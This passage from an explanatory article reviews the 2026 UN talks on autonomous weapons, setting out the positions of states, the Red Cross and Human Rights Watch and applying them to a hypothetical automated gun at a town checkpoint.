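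Before the conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block that majority. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop".

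Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October. Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate has a more definite purpose than the further round of discussion that Austria and Panama had feared. But a state that dislikes the eventual text can still refuse to make it binding, and two years is a long time to wait when armies are already using autonomous weapons.

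### What governments and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Before the September session, it proposed allowing others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that operate without meaningful human control.

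Governments that want a treaty don't all want the same one. Austria and South Africa called for a mandate to negotiate, while Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding rules and political commitments.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. The United States has also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. In September, its delegate wanted the next talks to spell out how existing law applies to these weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share what they do to comply. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

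Turkey joined the September consensus on conditions that its delegate read into the record, according to another United Nations transcript. It doesn't want the text to become a step towards a binding treaty. It interprets each "must" as a reminder of a state's existing obligations, and adds that it isn't a party to the 1977 protocol. It also understands the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

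### A gun at a checkpoint in a town

Suppose an army runs a checkpoint in a town during an armed conflict. A gun beside the barrier can select and fire at people by itself, and hundreds of civilians pass it every day. The table shows what each set of rules or proposals would mean for the gun.

| Rules or position | Could the gun fire at people by itself? | What the army would have to do |
|---|---|---|
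| American directive, 2023 version | Yes, after two senior reviews or a waiver | Test it realistically, complete legal reviews, train operators and allow "appropriate" human judgement |
| UN elements of September 2026 (not binding) | Only if the army can use it within the law of war | Exercise control and human judgement, directly or indirectly, and make sure that people can understand its effects |
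| Red Cross | No | Restrict any autonomous weapon there to objects that are military by nature |
| Human Rights Watch | No | Keep meaningful human control over any other autonomous weapon |
| States that want a treaty | Depends on the treaty; some want a ban on targeting people | Follow binding rules once they exist |
| Russia | Yes, if its use complies with existing law | Keep human control in a form that Russia chooses |
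| Turkey | Yes, within authorised limits and existing law | Set the limits beforehand; constant direct control isn't necessary |

The positions that answer "yes" permit less than they seem to, because the law of war still applies to the gun under all of these positions, including the rule that people are presumed to be civilians when their status is in doubt. At a town checkpoint, where most alerts may be false, a lawyer who asked for the expected number of wrongly selected civilians would have good reason to reject the gun. The more permissive positions leave that decision to each army's own lawyers and commanders, whose reasons may stay secret, while a ban would take it away from them.

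Turkey's reference to self-protection is a problem if it covers an unattended gun that shoots at anyone who comes close enough to damage it, because the gun could shoot a curious child. Such a gun is only equipment, so the army should protect it with a fence or a steel box instead.

The Red Cross proposal would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target people directly. The ban could also cover a gun whose operator approves every shot, if the gun has an automatic mode for firing at people. The army might have to remove that mode, not just promise to leave it off, so that no crew or commander could switch it on during an attack.

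If a gun's fully autonomous mode is removed, soldiers might react too slowly to a car bomb that the gun could have stopped on its own. Concrete barriers that force cars to slow down and turn give the operator more time, whether the driver is an attacker or a civilian with bad brakes.
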